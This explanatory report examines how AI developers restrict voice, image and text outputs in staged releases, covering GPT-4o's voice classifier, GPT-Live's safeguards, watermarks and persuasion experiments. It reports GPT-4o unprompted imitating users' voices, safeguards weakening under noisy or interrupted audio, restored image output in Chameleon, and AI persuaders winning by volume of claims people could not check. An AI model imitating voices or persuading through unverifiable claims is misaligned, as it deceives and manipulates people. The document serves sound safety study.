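# Restricting AI outputs to text, voice or images as a way to control risk in staged releases

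## Output modalities and staged release

A modality is a form in which an AI model takes in or gives out information, such as text, speech, images or video. Many current models handle several modalities, and their developers often release them with some kinds of output switched off or limited. For example, a model may produce text but not voice, speak but not copy a particular person's voice, or generate images but not of real people. Developers often present these limits, called modality restrictions, as a way to control risk while they learn how people use the system, and they usually loosen them later. It is not obvious that the restrictions work, because someone who cannot get a fake photograph from one company may get it from another, or may wait a few months for the first company to allow it.

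Modality restrictions, as discussed here, limit a model's outputs, not its inputs. A model may accept photographs and recordings but answer only in text. Inputs and outputs also carry different risks. A model that processes audio can identify a speaker by voice, which threatens privacy even if it replies in text. Speech output creates a risk of fraud because the model can imitate someone's voice.

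### Staged release and GPT-2

Staged release means making a system available in steps, by audience, feature or capability, with a decision before each step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places it on a scale of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The time between steps is for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. This period has no standard length, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

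The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published the smallest version that month, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It followed with a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's reasons. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts. Larger versions tended to write more coherent text, so size was a rough proxy for danger, and staff could use what they learned from one version when deciding about the next. Meanwhile, OpenAI arranged for four research institutions to study misuse, bias and the detection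 of machine-written text. It also published samples from all four sizes in May so that others could train detectors.

OpenAI staff watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found some people discussing it, though fewer by May, and almost no one acting on it. They acknowledged that they could not easily observe well-resourced groups such as state agencies, and they expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. Meanwhile, students elsewhere had rebuilt the model. One, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

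It is hard to tell whether staging worked. There was little misuse, but that could also be because few people wanted to misuse a model that still needed a lot of human oversight to produce convincing messages. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the effect of one developer's decision often depends on what other developers publish, a lesson that applies to every later case. They expected staged release to be somewhat useful for models that generate images, video and audio, but they also expected new problems with those models.

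In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, the file of learned parameters that lets anyone run the model. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which made the remaining stages pointless.

### GPT-4o's text-first launch

GPT-2 produced only text, so OpenAI staged its release by model size. With a model that has several kinds of output, a developer can also stage the release by output type. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (13 May 2024) describes a single neural network that accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces any mix of text, audio and images. The version OpenAI released to the public that day accepted text and images and produced only text.

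Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT could already talk through a cascaded voice system, a chain of three models in which one transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. The second model received only text, so it could not detect the user's tone or background noise, and it could not produce laughter or singing. Replies took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o is a native multimodal model, meaning that one network handles all the modalities directly, and it answers speech in about a third of a second on average. In May 2024, OpenAI therefore held back a newer, more expressive kind of speech from a product that already offered synthetic speech.

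The text-only launch of GPT-4o was a product decision and did not reflect a limit of the model. The new voice reached a small number of paying subscribers in late July 2024 (Axios, 2024), and image output followed in March 2025, but the model could produce both much earlier. OpenAI had demonstrated the voice in May 2024, when it sang, read stories with dramatic effect and calmed a nervous speaker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, reports that outside red teamers (people who probe a system for faults) worked with successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. The earliest of these already produced audio, and a later one produced images as well.

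OpenAI said it had to finish work on technical infrastructure and usability, as well as safety, before releasing the other outputs. It did not say how much each mattered to the decision. Many staged rollouts leave the same doubt, because a company that is short of servers may publish much the same announcement as one that is worried about fraud. OpenAI does seem to have meant the restriction to be temporary. Its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says the company had long believed image generation should be a primary capability of its language models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published the same day, acknowledges that the new output brought "some new risks".

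### Five degrees of restriction

The bluntest restriction is to withhold a modality altogether. In June 2024 Meta released two versions of Chameleon, a research model designed to read and produce both text and images, with text output only (Meta, 2024). The company wrote that "risks remain" and that it was not releasing the image generation model. It did not mention servers or usability, so Chameleon is a clearer example than GPT-4o of an output withheld because of risk. Chameleon also shows that developers cannot rely on this restriction for open-weight models, which people can download and run outside the developer's control. *ANOLE* (2024) describes how outside researchers trained Chameleon further, within weeks of its release, so that it produced images again.

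A developer can also release a modality but restrict what it can produce. GPT-4o's technology could in principle imitate a person's voice from a short recording, which would help a fraudster impersonate them. OpenAI therefore allowed only preset voices, made with voice actors, and added an automatic check that cuts off any other voice. In testing, the model had also, on rare occasions, imitated the user's own voice without being asked.

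Other restrictions allow a modality but bar certain content in it, such as images of real people. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o, reasoning that it may be "more evocative or harmful" than the same material in text. During the first limited release of the voice, the company also instructed the model not to sing at all, as a precaution over copyright, although it had sung in the May demonstration. Such bans depend on recognising the content, and Solaiman points out that filters may fail to tell sexual content from other nudity, or consensual material from non-consensual. That is an argument for cruder measures, at least until the filters improve.

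Google has limited who may use certain types of output. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Hassabis (2024), the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced that all developers could get text output from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only early-access partners could get speech and images. Three months later, Google opened image output to developers in every region then supported by Google AI Studio, its site for trying out models (Kampf and Brichtova, 2025, *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*). Approved users can get around such restrictions by sharing a login or a screen. Solaiman still thinks the restrictions have some value because they add a barrier.

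The remaining degree limits the surfaces that offer the output. A surface is a place where people can use a model, such as a website, a phone app or an API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) accompanied the July 2026 launch of GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex voice model, which can listen and speak at the same time. It became the default voice for paying ChatGPT users. Outside developers got access in September, as OpenAI announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026). The two surfaces differ partly in who controls the voice. OpenAI decides how it behaves in ChatGPT, whereas the API lets other businesses steer how it speaks and acts.

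Developers combine these measures. OpenAI first released GPT-4o's new voice to a small group of subscribers inside ChatGPT, with preset voices, no singing, and limits on erotic and violent speech. A developer can lift one limit and keep the rest, so a voice feature rarely has a single release date.

### Restrictions on form and rules on content

A modality restriction limits the form of an output, while a content rule limits what the output conveys in any form. For example, the October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, bars erotica and extreme gore in text, audio and visual content, except in suitable contexts such as science, history, news and art. The company's 2024 argument about erotic speech was about modality, since it rested on sound being more evocative than print. As a rough test, a restriction is on modality if the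 developer would allow the same content in a different one.

*ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI adapted its policy on biological risk, first written for text, to an image generator, which can produce images containing writing. To test the model, OpenAI asked it questions about biology and hacking, had it draw a picture showing its working and answer, and graded the answer in the picture. The model fell below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in both fields, but OpenAI applied the biological policy to images anyway. This is a content rule extended to images, though it resembles a modality restriction because it concerns images and has its own enforcement mechanisms.

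Modality hardly matters for dangerous instructions, because a recipe for a weapon is as useful read aloud as written down. Training against such answers also seems to carry over fairly well from text to speech. When OpenAI converted its text safety tests into speech, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of text cases and 93% of audio cases. Restricting a modality is easier to justify when the modality itself adds to the harm.

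### Three risks that may depend on form

Persuasion, emotional attachment and abuse are the main candidates.

Spoken output might persuade people when the same words in text would not. Red teamers who tested GPT-4o worried that false claims would be more convincing in audio, especially if the model spoke with emotion.

People who are attached to a chatbot can become emotionally dependent on it, so that they feel they need it and are distressed when separated from it. A humanlike voice may encourage people to treat the chatbot as a companion. OpenAI noted that some early testers said things to GPT-4o such as "This is our last day together."

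Abuse here means using an output against a real person, for example with a cloned voice or non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or undressed depictions made or shared without the person's consent). Unlike a written description, a realistic picture or recording can pass for evidence. OpenAI says the added realism of its 2026 image model could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes.

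These are hypotheses, and some may be true while others are false. Voice might matter a good deal for attachment and very little for persuasion. In 2023, Solaiman found no standard way to compare what systems can do across modalities, which makes such comparisons difficult.

### Harm prevented, delayed or displaced

A restriction that addresses a real risk prevents harm if people who would have misused the output give up. It delays harm if they misuse the output once the developer releases it, and displaces harm if they turn to another modality, surface or provider.

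A restriction can prevent misuse, displace it or delay it, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose fraudsters make 100 scam calls a month with one company's voice model, and the company then bars voice cloning. Calls made with its model fall to zero. If the fraudsters now make 90 calls a month with a rival's model, the restriction has prevented 10 calls a month and displaced 90. If nobody moves to a rival, but the company restores cloning after six months and the calls resume, the restriction has delayed further calls by six months. While the ban lasts, the company's own records show zero calls in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the product and from after the restriction ends. It also requires some idea of what would have happened without the restriction, which was missing for GPT-2.

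Delay can still help if people use the time. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine months of GPT-2's staged release would give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more wary of what it read. Displacement is rarely complete, since the alternative may cost more, work less well or take skill to run. But displacement can also increase risk if people leave a guarded product for one without safeguards.

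The OpenAI Model Spec allows models to translate or reformat restricted text that a user supplies, partly because many other tools can do the same and the added risk is small. If the same argument applied to voices and images, a company could drop almost any restriction as soon as a competitor did. The strength of the argument depends on how many people actually go to the competitor.

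## How an output is switched off or narrowed

A developer can stop a request when the user opens the feature, when the request arrives, while the model composes its reply, or while the reply is on its way to the user. Controls at these points fail in different ways, and some are much easier than others to lift later, so developers usually combine several.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone talking to GPT-4o in ChatGPT plays it a recording of a colleague and asks for a voicemail in the colleague's voice saying that a meeting has moved. OpenAI described the controls in this example in its 2024 system card, except for the provenance mark at the end, which came later.

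Before the model runs, an access gate checks whether the account may use voice on the surface the request came from. A developer can withhold a modality entirely by closing the gate to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's speech in May 2024. The gate is more reliable than most other controls because it does not have to recognise harmful content, and the developer can open it later without retraining the model. A gate can also restrict only some users or uses. Parents can turn off ChatGPT's voice for a teenager, OpenAI makes businesses apply for custom voices, and some companies that offer voice cloning require a recording of the speaker's consent. But a gate protects only the surface it is on, and xAI left some surfaces open when it restricted images from its chatbot Grok in January 2026.

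The user in the example has access, so the next control is an input check. A moderation model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful language, processes a transcript of what the user said. It would block a request for erotic or violent speech. A message about a meeting contains no harmful language for the model to detect, because the harm is in the voice.

The request then reaches the main model, which may refuse it. Developers teach refusal during post-training, a later stage of training in which the model learns from examples of good replies. Trained refusal can depend on the whole request, including how it sounds, but it is not fully reliable. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, while still allowing it to name the source of a famous quotation. In tests, the released model correctly refused 98% of the forbidden requests, up from 83% before, and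 correctly complied with 83% of the permitted ones, up from 70%.

If the model goes ahead, it generates the sound a piece at a time. An output classifier, a separate model that can block what the main model produces, compares the voice with the preset one and stops the audio if they differ. The voicemail should therefore come out in a preset voice or not at all. The moderation model also processes a transcript of the reply.

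The last control is a provenance mark, a signal in the file that identifies its source. It does not stop the user from getting the recording, but it may help others find out later that a machine made it.

### Speech with and without a text stage

A cascaded voice system produces each reply as text before a speech model reads it aloud. The developer can therefore run a text filter over the whole reply and withhold it if necessary. The filter covers nearly everything the listener will hear, since the speech model only reads the text. The system will not imitate the user's voice unless the developer has chosen a speech model that can copy voices. The drawback is lower quality. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the replies of the original ChatGPT voice as "slow and stilted", and acknowledges that the chain could lose information between models.

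A native speech model generates the sound directly, so there may be no finished script to check. The developer can transcribe the audio and filter the transcript, but the transcript leaves out everything except the words. Waiting for the complete reply before checking it slows the conversation, and speed was one of the main reasons for building a native model. But if the system plays the audio as the model generates it, the user may hear the start of a bad reply before a check cuts it off. GPT-4o's voice classifier runs during generation, but OpenAI's system card does not give the delay between the start of a wrong voice and the cut-off, so it is unclear how much of that voice a user might hear.

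Native models have one potential safety advantage. They receive the sound itself, so a developer could train them to take account of a user who sounds drunk, frightened or about ten years old.

### GPT-4o's voice controls

OpenAI restricted GPT-4o's voice in two layers, the first of which was post-training. Each audio training example included a sample of a chosen voice in the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and an ideal reply in that voice. This trained GPT-4o to keep to the voice its developer supplied. It did not remove the model's ability to produce other voices, so GPT-4o could still, on rare occasions, imitate the user.

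OpenAI used an output classifier to detect when the model spoke in the wrong voice. It tested the classifier on speech in other preset voices, on clips in which the model had adopted a voice from the prompt, and on various human recordings. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation from the correct voice, and that the system ends the conversation when it detects one.

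OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model on transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's, and blocked output in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI also updated some text filters to work on audio conversations and built new ones to detect and block music, because of copyright.

OpenAI had a stricter rule for erotic and violent speech, which it barred because it might do more harm when heard than when read. But it enforced the ban by running the moderation model on a transcript of the user's request. This check would catch someone who asks outright for an erotic story. It is less suited to catching an innocuous request that gets a suggestive reply, although the general moderation of GPT-4o's own transcripts might catch some of those. It could also block people with good reasons to mention violence, such as someone describing an assault. OpenAI published no precision or recall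 for this filter, so it is hard to say how often either mistake happened.

### How many conversations end by mistake

OpenAI published precision and recall figures for the voice classifier. In English, precision was 0.96, meaning that of every 100 conversations the classifier ended, 96 contained a wrong voice and 4 did not. Recall was 1.0, meaning that the classifier blocked everything it should have. In other languages, precision was 0.95, so 5 of every 100 conversations it ended were ended by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that the system ended more non-English conversations than necessary and called this a matter of product quality and usability.

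A precision of 0.96 means that about 4% of the conversations the system cuts off are cut off by mistake, not 4% of all conversations. The number of mistakes depends on how often the model departs from its preset voice, and OpenAI said only that unintentional imitation was rare. If the model departs from it in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and precision is 0.96 in ordinary use, the classifier ends those 100 conversations and about 4 others.

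But precision can be much higher on a test set than in ordinary use. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, perfect recall and a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4.2% of the harmless half. At that false-alarm rate, it would wrongly end about 4,160 of the 99,900 ordinary conversations, and only around 2% of the conversations it ended would have contained a wrong voice. The published figures are compatible with either 4 or 4,160 mistakes, but the true number may well be nearer to 4, since users would presumably notice if the system cut off one call in 24 for no reason.

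The perfect recall also deserves caution, because OpenAI did not give the number of samples. As a rule of thumb, a test with no misses in 300 independent samples is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. It still makes sense to set this classifier to err towards stopping, since a dropped call is annoying but a convincing imitation of someone's voice could cost a victim their savings.

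### Comparing safety in text and audio

OpenAI reused its written safety tests to check whether GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech. It converted each written request to audio with Voice Engine, its speech-synthesis model, and played the audio to GPT-4o. It then graded a transcript of the spoken reply with the same rule-based classifier it used for text.

| Measure | Text | Audio |
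|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Harmless requests that the model did not wrongly refuse | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI described these results as strong transfer. In a fuller set of results in the same card's appendix, audio does slightly better than text on both measures, scoring 1.00 against 0.99 for avoiding unsafe replies and 0.91 against 0.89 for avoiding unnecessary refusals. OpenAI did not explain why the two sets differ. The gap between text and audio is small in both, so which one scores higher probably doesn't matter much.

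These tests are good evidence only of whether a model that refuses a typed request will also refuse a clean, synthetic reading of it. OpenAI noted that synthetic requests may not represent real ones, which vary in intonation and come with background noise and other people talking. It did check accents, using 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and three of its preset voices, and found no overall difference in safety behaviour. Grading a transcript also leaves out how the reply sounds. A reply could pass as text and still be more harmful when spoken, which is the concern behind the ban on erotic speech. OpenAI had to test persuasion separately, on human participants.

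*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that most of the models tested were less safe when requests came as speech than when they came as text. For many of them, including some that looked safe on average, safety also varied considerably with the emotion in the speaker's voice. GPT-4o's near-parity between speech and text may reflect better training, an easier test or both. A developer adding speech cannot assume that safeguards built for text will work as well for speech.

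### Where the controls are weak

Transcripts lose tone, so a text filter gets the same input whether a sentence was spoken as a joke or a threat. The main model does receive the sound, but *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of tests for speech models, gives some reason to doubt that relying on it works yet. Safeguards that looked strong in text often weakened when the right response depended on the speaker's manner or surroundings. The models usually detected cues such as a child's voice or the presence of a bystander, but replied as though they made no difference.

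Adding a second control reduces risk only if it catches what the first misses. Suppose a model wrongly answers 7 harmful requests in 100, and a transcript filter catches nine-tenths of the harmful replies. If the two fail independently, fewer than one request in 100 gets through. But if the model fails mainly on requests where the danger lies in the tone, which a transcript doesn't record, the filter will miss most of the same ones and the total will stay close to 7. GPT-4o's voice classifier avoids this problem because it works on the sound itself. Its task is also unusually easy, because it only has to check whether a voice matches the approved one. A classifier for menace or seductiveness would be much harder to build.

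OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety behaviour became less robust when the audio input was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes, and when users interrupted the model, intentionally or not, while it was speaking. The company gave no figures and described the countermeasures for this group of problems as nascent or still in development. These conditions are common in everyday phone use, so some failures would occur without anyone trying to cause them.

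### GPT-Live's safeguards

GPT-Live-1 makes safety checks harder to time. Its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, which began with GPT-4o's speech, waited for the user to stop speaking, so a completed request could be checked before the reply began. GPT-Live-1 is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it doesn't need to wait for that pause. According to OpenAI, it decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, interrupt or call on a tool, and the user may still be talking when it does.

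OpenAI therefore checks both sides of the conversation continuously. The controls it described in 2024 mostly blocked a reply or ended the conversation. The newer system can also steer the model towards a safer reply while it is speaking, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text on the screen. It ends the conversation only in higher-risk cases. For conversations that may involve biological or chemical weapons, automated monitors can end the call or worsen the service for users who repeatedly abuse it.

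The milder interventions seem like an improvement because they do less harm when used by mistake. A system that can only end the conversation needs fairly strong evidence of danger before acting, whereas an unnecessary change of subject barely inconveniences the user. OpenAI could therefore set its classifiers to react to weaker signs of danger. It has not published how often each intervention happens or how often it is mistaken, so whether this works in practice is unknown.

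GPT-Live also brings back part of the cascade by passing harder questions to a text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and speaking the result. OpenAI says that the delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that did it. That is reassuring inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI chooses the model. In the API, however, developers can connect GPT-Live-1 to another company's model, so the safety training behind a spoken answer may not be OpenAI's. The API version also supplies transcripts of the user's speech and the text of its own replies, so developers can run filters on both.

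OpenAI kept the preset voices (ChatGPT now has nine) and safeguards against imitating real people. Unwanted imitation seems to have become less of a problem. Red teamers tested the model without the surrounding safeguards, and OpenAI reports that it complied with the company's policies by default in areas including voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI used the early findings to prioritize mitigations for risks such as sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, its term for emotional dependence on the chatbot.

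### GPT-Live's test results

The tests also changed. For one set, OpenAI used real recordings, with personal information removed, from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. For another, it generated requests from its safety policies, focusing on difficult and rare cases, and converted them to speech. This resembles the 2024 method, but OpenAI designed the new requests to target weak spots in its voice models. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The "mini" models serve free users.

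| Category and type of request | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, real | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance, synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Self-harm, real | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm, synthetic | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Sexual content, real | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
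| Sexual content, synthetic | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Scores improved most clearly on self-harm, where both new models did better on both kinds of request. Scores for illicit behaviour rose even more on real recordings, from 0.74 to 0.97 for the larger model. Scores for sexual content were already close to the maximum on real recordings and stayed there. The larger model's mental health score stayed at 0.90 on real recordings but rose from 0.57 to 0.84 on synthetic ones.

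These numbers don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built the real-recording tests around cases where Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses, and the synthetic tests around areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. This selection probably makes the new models look better by comparison. A student given only the exam questions that an equally able classmate struggled with will tend to score higher than the classmate did. The selection may account for some of GPT-Live's advantage, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.72 to 0.98.

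The same bias makes the emotional reliance result more worrying. GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on real recordings, 0.82 against 0.88, even though the test was built around the predecessor's weaknesses. OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant, and it may be noise. But the smaller model showed no sign of improvement on real recordings either, while both models improved a great deal on synthetic requests. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that strong synthetic results may not carry over to them. This gap seems especially likely for emotional dependence, which can develop over weeks of conversations without any single request looking alarming. OpenAI launched the model anyway and said it would monitor emotional reliance over the longer term.

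*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that OpenAI compared the new voice product only with its own earlier one. OpenAI did not include text results, as it had in the GPT-4o card, so the comparisons do not show whether talking to ChatGPT is now as safe as typing to it. OpenAI also did not report precision and recall for the new voice safeguards. Red teamers tested distorted audio, and OpenAI describes its mitigations as robust but gives no figures. The 2026 tests are more realistic than those of 2024, but OpenAI disclosed less in these respects. OpenAI has since added a card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, to its *Deployment safety* page.

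### Audio watermarks

In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images. On 31 July, about three weeks after GPT-Live's launch, it began adding SynthID to supported audio from ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company had already used an audio watermark in Voice Engine. In October, OpenAI announced an extension of SynthID to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act.

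A watermark is a signal inside the content, in this case the sound. It complements metadata, which is information attached to the file. OpenAI's metadata follows C2PA, an industry standard that uses cryptographic signatures, and can record who made a file and how they edited it. Metadata carries more detail than a watermark but is easier to lose, since uploading a file or converting its format may remove it. OpenAI says watermarks can better survive changes such as a screenshot of an image, but it does not give comparable evidence for sound, such as how often the mark survives a phone line or re-recording from a loudspeaker.

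Anyone can upload an audio file to OpenAI's public checking tool, which looks for both signals. A positive result is informative, but a negative one means little because the file may have lost its signals or come from another company's model. The tool also needs a file, so it is not much help to someone deciding whether to send money while on the phone with a fraudster. It could be more useful to banks, platforms and investigators, who collect recordings afterwards and can check them in bulk through the API. If they counted the fraudulent recordings that carried OpenAI's signals, they would have a minimum figure for the misuse of its voices, independent of the company's own records. They could not tell from the other recordings how many fraudsters had switched to a different provider.

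## Persuasion by text, voice and video

A synthetic voice can influence people by making an argument more convincing or by making them think someone else is speaking. A woman who sends money after a call in her son's cloned voice does so only because she believes he is the caller. Similarly, a faked video of a politician taking a bribe works only on viewers who think it is real. By contrast, a chatbot arguing aloud for a sugar tax makes the same argument in any voice.

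Impersonation and persuasion call for different restrictions. Limiting a model to preset voices makes it harder to impersonate a particular person, but the model can still use those voices to argue for anything. To justify withholding speech or video because of persuasion, a developer would need evidence that an argument sways people more when they hear or watch it than when they read it.

### GPT-4o's persuasion tests in 2024

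OpenAI tested GPT-4o's text and voice for persuasion and rated each against preregistered thresholds. Voice was rated low risk, while text "marginally" crossed into medium. Neither rating blocked release, because only a high rating would have required OpenAI to withhold the model until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, but the evaluation remains a rare case of a developer testing two modalities for persuasion.

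For text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases.

To test persuasion by voice, OpenAI had over 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races listen to an audio clip or hold a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. It then measured the shift in their stated party preferences. AI clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. Each percentage has a different human baseline, so the two do not show whether the AI's clips or its conversations were more persuasive. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for AI conversations and -0.72% for AI clips. OpenAI gave no margins of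 error, but effects this small may well be zero.

OpenAI's tests cannot establish whether GPT-4o was less persuasive aloud than in writing, because the method changed between them. The text test was about opinions on particular topics, whereas the voice test was about party preference, which is probably harder to shift. The text test also compared GPT-4o's chatbots with human-written articles, which cannot answer a reader's objections, while the voice test compared its spoken conversations with those of people, who could.

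That second difference may matter a lot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a text conversation than through a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. If human persuaders gain anything similar from conversation, the voice model was compared with a much stronger human baseline than the text model was. The two ratings are therefore very weak evidence about whether voice or text is more persuasive. They are some evidence against the red teamers' fear that emotive speech would make false claims more convincing, but OpenAI did not report how emotively the model spoke in the test.

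### AI against expert persuaders in text

Research up to mid-2025 suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference, although results varied widely between studies. They examined whether the model, topic or conversation style explained this variation, but did not code for modality.

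A much larger set of experiments has since found AI clearly more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody in the experiments spoke or appeared on video, so the finding covers only text.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. Their partner, assigned at random, was an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders moved people about 13 points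 further than the control conversation did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the humans except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

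The AI also raised more in small donations than human canvassers did. In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A large part of the decay may therefore come after the one-week follow-up that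 OpenAI used in 2024.

### The information-quantity explanation

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write. The AI replied with 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI was winning because it could give people more information, and they tested this in two ways.

The researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive by giving 43 of them about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. But they were only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

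The researchers then limited the AI to about the same message length and response time as the debaters. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% when only accurate claims were counted. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were inaccurate.

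The slowed AI persuaded participants less than the full-speed version, even though they rated it 7.5 points more humanlike. In these experiments, seeming more human did not make up for giving less information. This is relevant to voice because people often expect speech to persuade by making a machine seem human.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not fully establish it. The researchers reduced length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Waiting a minute and a half for a short message may also put people off for reasons unrelated to information, and participants did enjoy talking to the slowed AI less. The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims either, so the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, though a strong one.

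The explanation also fits opinions better than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), another study led by Hackenburg, compared AI models and persuasion strategies by how much participants said they had learned. In the second of its two experiments, learning was strongly correlated with attitude change (0.85) but not with changes in behaviour (-0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. The Save the Children result suggests that other information can still prompt action, because the AI there was told to explain what a donation would achieve. But if actions depend less on the amount of information, tone of voice could matter more.

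### Whether speech would slow the AI down

If the AI's advantage comes from delivering information quickly, restricting it to speech might reduce that advantage. This is an inference, since all of Hackenburg's conversations were in writing, and I think the effect is probably smaller than it first appears.

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say, compared with about 75 seconds to read carefully at a typical 240 words a minute. The slowed AI delivered only about 36 words a minute, so ordinary speech is about four times faster than the pace at which the debaters were evenly matched.

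The claim counts allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect an AI would lose by making fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving should reduce persuasion by about the same number of points. Going from 37 claims to 12, which is about 1.6 halvings, reduced it by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per halving. If speech halved the number of claims, the AI would lose roughly a fifth of its effect. That reduction is worth having, but the AI would still be about as persuasive as the best human group was in text.

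People could also make far more claims in a spoken debate, since a debater who types 34 words a minute can say 150. The AI's lead might shrink mainly for this reason, even if the AI remained almost as persuasive. GPT-4o's 2024 results, in which human speakers did better than the AI, are consistent with this explanation, but the measures and instructions were too different to test it.

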